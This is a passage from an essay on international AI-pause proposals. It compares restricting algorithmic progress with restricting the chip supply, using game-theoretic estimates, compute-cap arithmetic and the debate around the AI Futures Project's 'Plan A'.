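Gan chose the payoffs, and the dates depend heavily on them. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. The 32% is also not very safe, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

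Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far longer than 18.9 months, but its compute would also grow more slowly by then. In Gan's example, compute grows about ninefold in 18.9 months. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the same growth would take about 4.7 years, so Plan A's pause might last nearly long enough, all else being equal.

An agreement probably wouldn't be possible under Plan A, which makes all algorithms public and brings China much closer to America in compute. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. At his baseline cost of inspections, two such countries could never reach an agreement, but they could at half that cost. Davidson also dislikes how Plan A narrows the gap, because China would be much better placed to win the race that followed if the deal collapsed.

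All of these results depend on compute growing during the pause. If the stock of chips stopped growing on the first day, a secret project would always need the same share of it, and the follower's 12 months would not shrink. Limiting chips also slows an unpaused takeoff more than limiting research does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that halving the share of compute spent on research lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1, because growing hardware makes up for most of the cut. By the same equation, also stopping all hardware growth on the first day lengthens it to about 32 months.

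### Limiting the chip supply instead

Some people who broadly support Plan A would therefore limit chips rather than algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them proposed a "Plan A*" that would let algorithms improve but slow their progress by heavily restricting compute, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues supports the idea that scarce compute also slows algorithmic progress, but it leaves out AI doing research, so it doesn't show whether the restriction would prevent an explosion.

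A stricter version would dismantle the factories and the machines that equip them, leaving very little hardware to release suddenly. If the agreement collapsed, countries would need years to rebuild the supply, and the rebuilding would be visible by satellite. Plan A includes a "Plan S", which aims to gain more than 25 years, and one of the authors conceded in the same discussion that it might be better than Plan A.

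But scarcity makes a hidden stock of chips more valuable. Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s. If legal developers have 50 million, the government has 0.2% of the total and can do little that they can't. Its share rises to 20% if a treaty has left them with only 400,000. Running at 30% of their top speed, the hidden chips could also complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, about as large as present ones, in 39 days.

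Better software also makes any fixed compute limit less effective over time. The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run, roughly what 100 H100s can do in a year, would stop developers from matching the results of today's largest runs, but only until efficiency had improved a hundredfold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until a run under the cap matches a present run of 10^26 FLOP | Cap needed after five years to have the same effect |
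|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 13 months | 7.2 years | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10^19 FLOP |

The middle row's cap after five years is less than the computation a single H100 could do in six months. A regulator would then have to watch universities, hospitals and small companies instead of a few dozen data centres. The slowest rate best suits a world in which hardware no longer grows. Lowering the cap regularly would help only as long as inspectors could find everyone who owned enough chips to matter.

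One critic of Plan A in that discussion expects researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. In that case neither a cap on training runs nor a ban on factories would be enough, so he would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research. Others replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It would also leave the American and Chinese governments both knowing the algorithm and able to run it in secret.

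Modest hardware is less useful than its total computing power suggests, though. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, points out that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100 because they have limited memory and slow connections. This makes it hard to get around a cap by collecting old laptops, but it doesn't stop someone from running an algorithm that needs only a few good chips.

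### The case for each choice

Holding back software while the supply of chips grows makes the most sense for someone who trusts inspections and the threat of retaliation to enforce a deal, and who thinks readable reasoning is the best hope of aligning AI. If the deal holds, researchers can study large, capable models for years. If it fails, they and everyone else will have the additional chips.

Davidson leans towards instead starting with a ban on new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could still switch to building more hardware, although it would take a while. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying expensive data centres and factories, which people would resist. A reader of Forethought's article objected that software progress is much less predictable than hardware progress. A new method might suddenly learn from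 far less data, and two governments would struggle to agree on which research to allow.

Davidson's argument about keeping options open also has a gap, because nobody can take back a leaked algorithm, whereas determined governments can destroy chips. He proposes better security and favoring algorithms that work only on large amounts of hardware. These remedies would help most if the hidden projects were small, and a ban on new chips makes that more likely.

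Dismantling the supply chain makes sense for someone who thinks alignment will take decades. If they are right, Plan A's ten years would end with the problem unsolved and the hardware in place. The plan's rules would allow the pause to continue indefinitely, but every extra year of hardware growth would make the pause harder to enforce. Dismantling avoids that, but it would mean giving up most of the benefits of AI in the meantime, and it would need at least as much agreement between governments as Plan A does.
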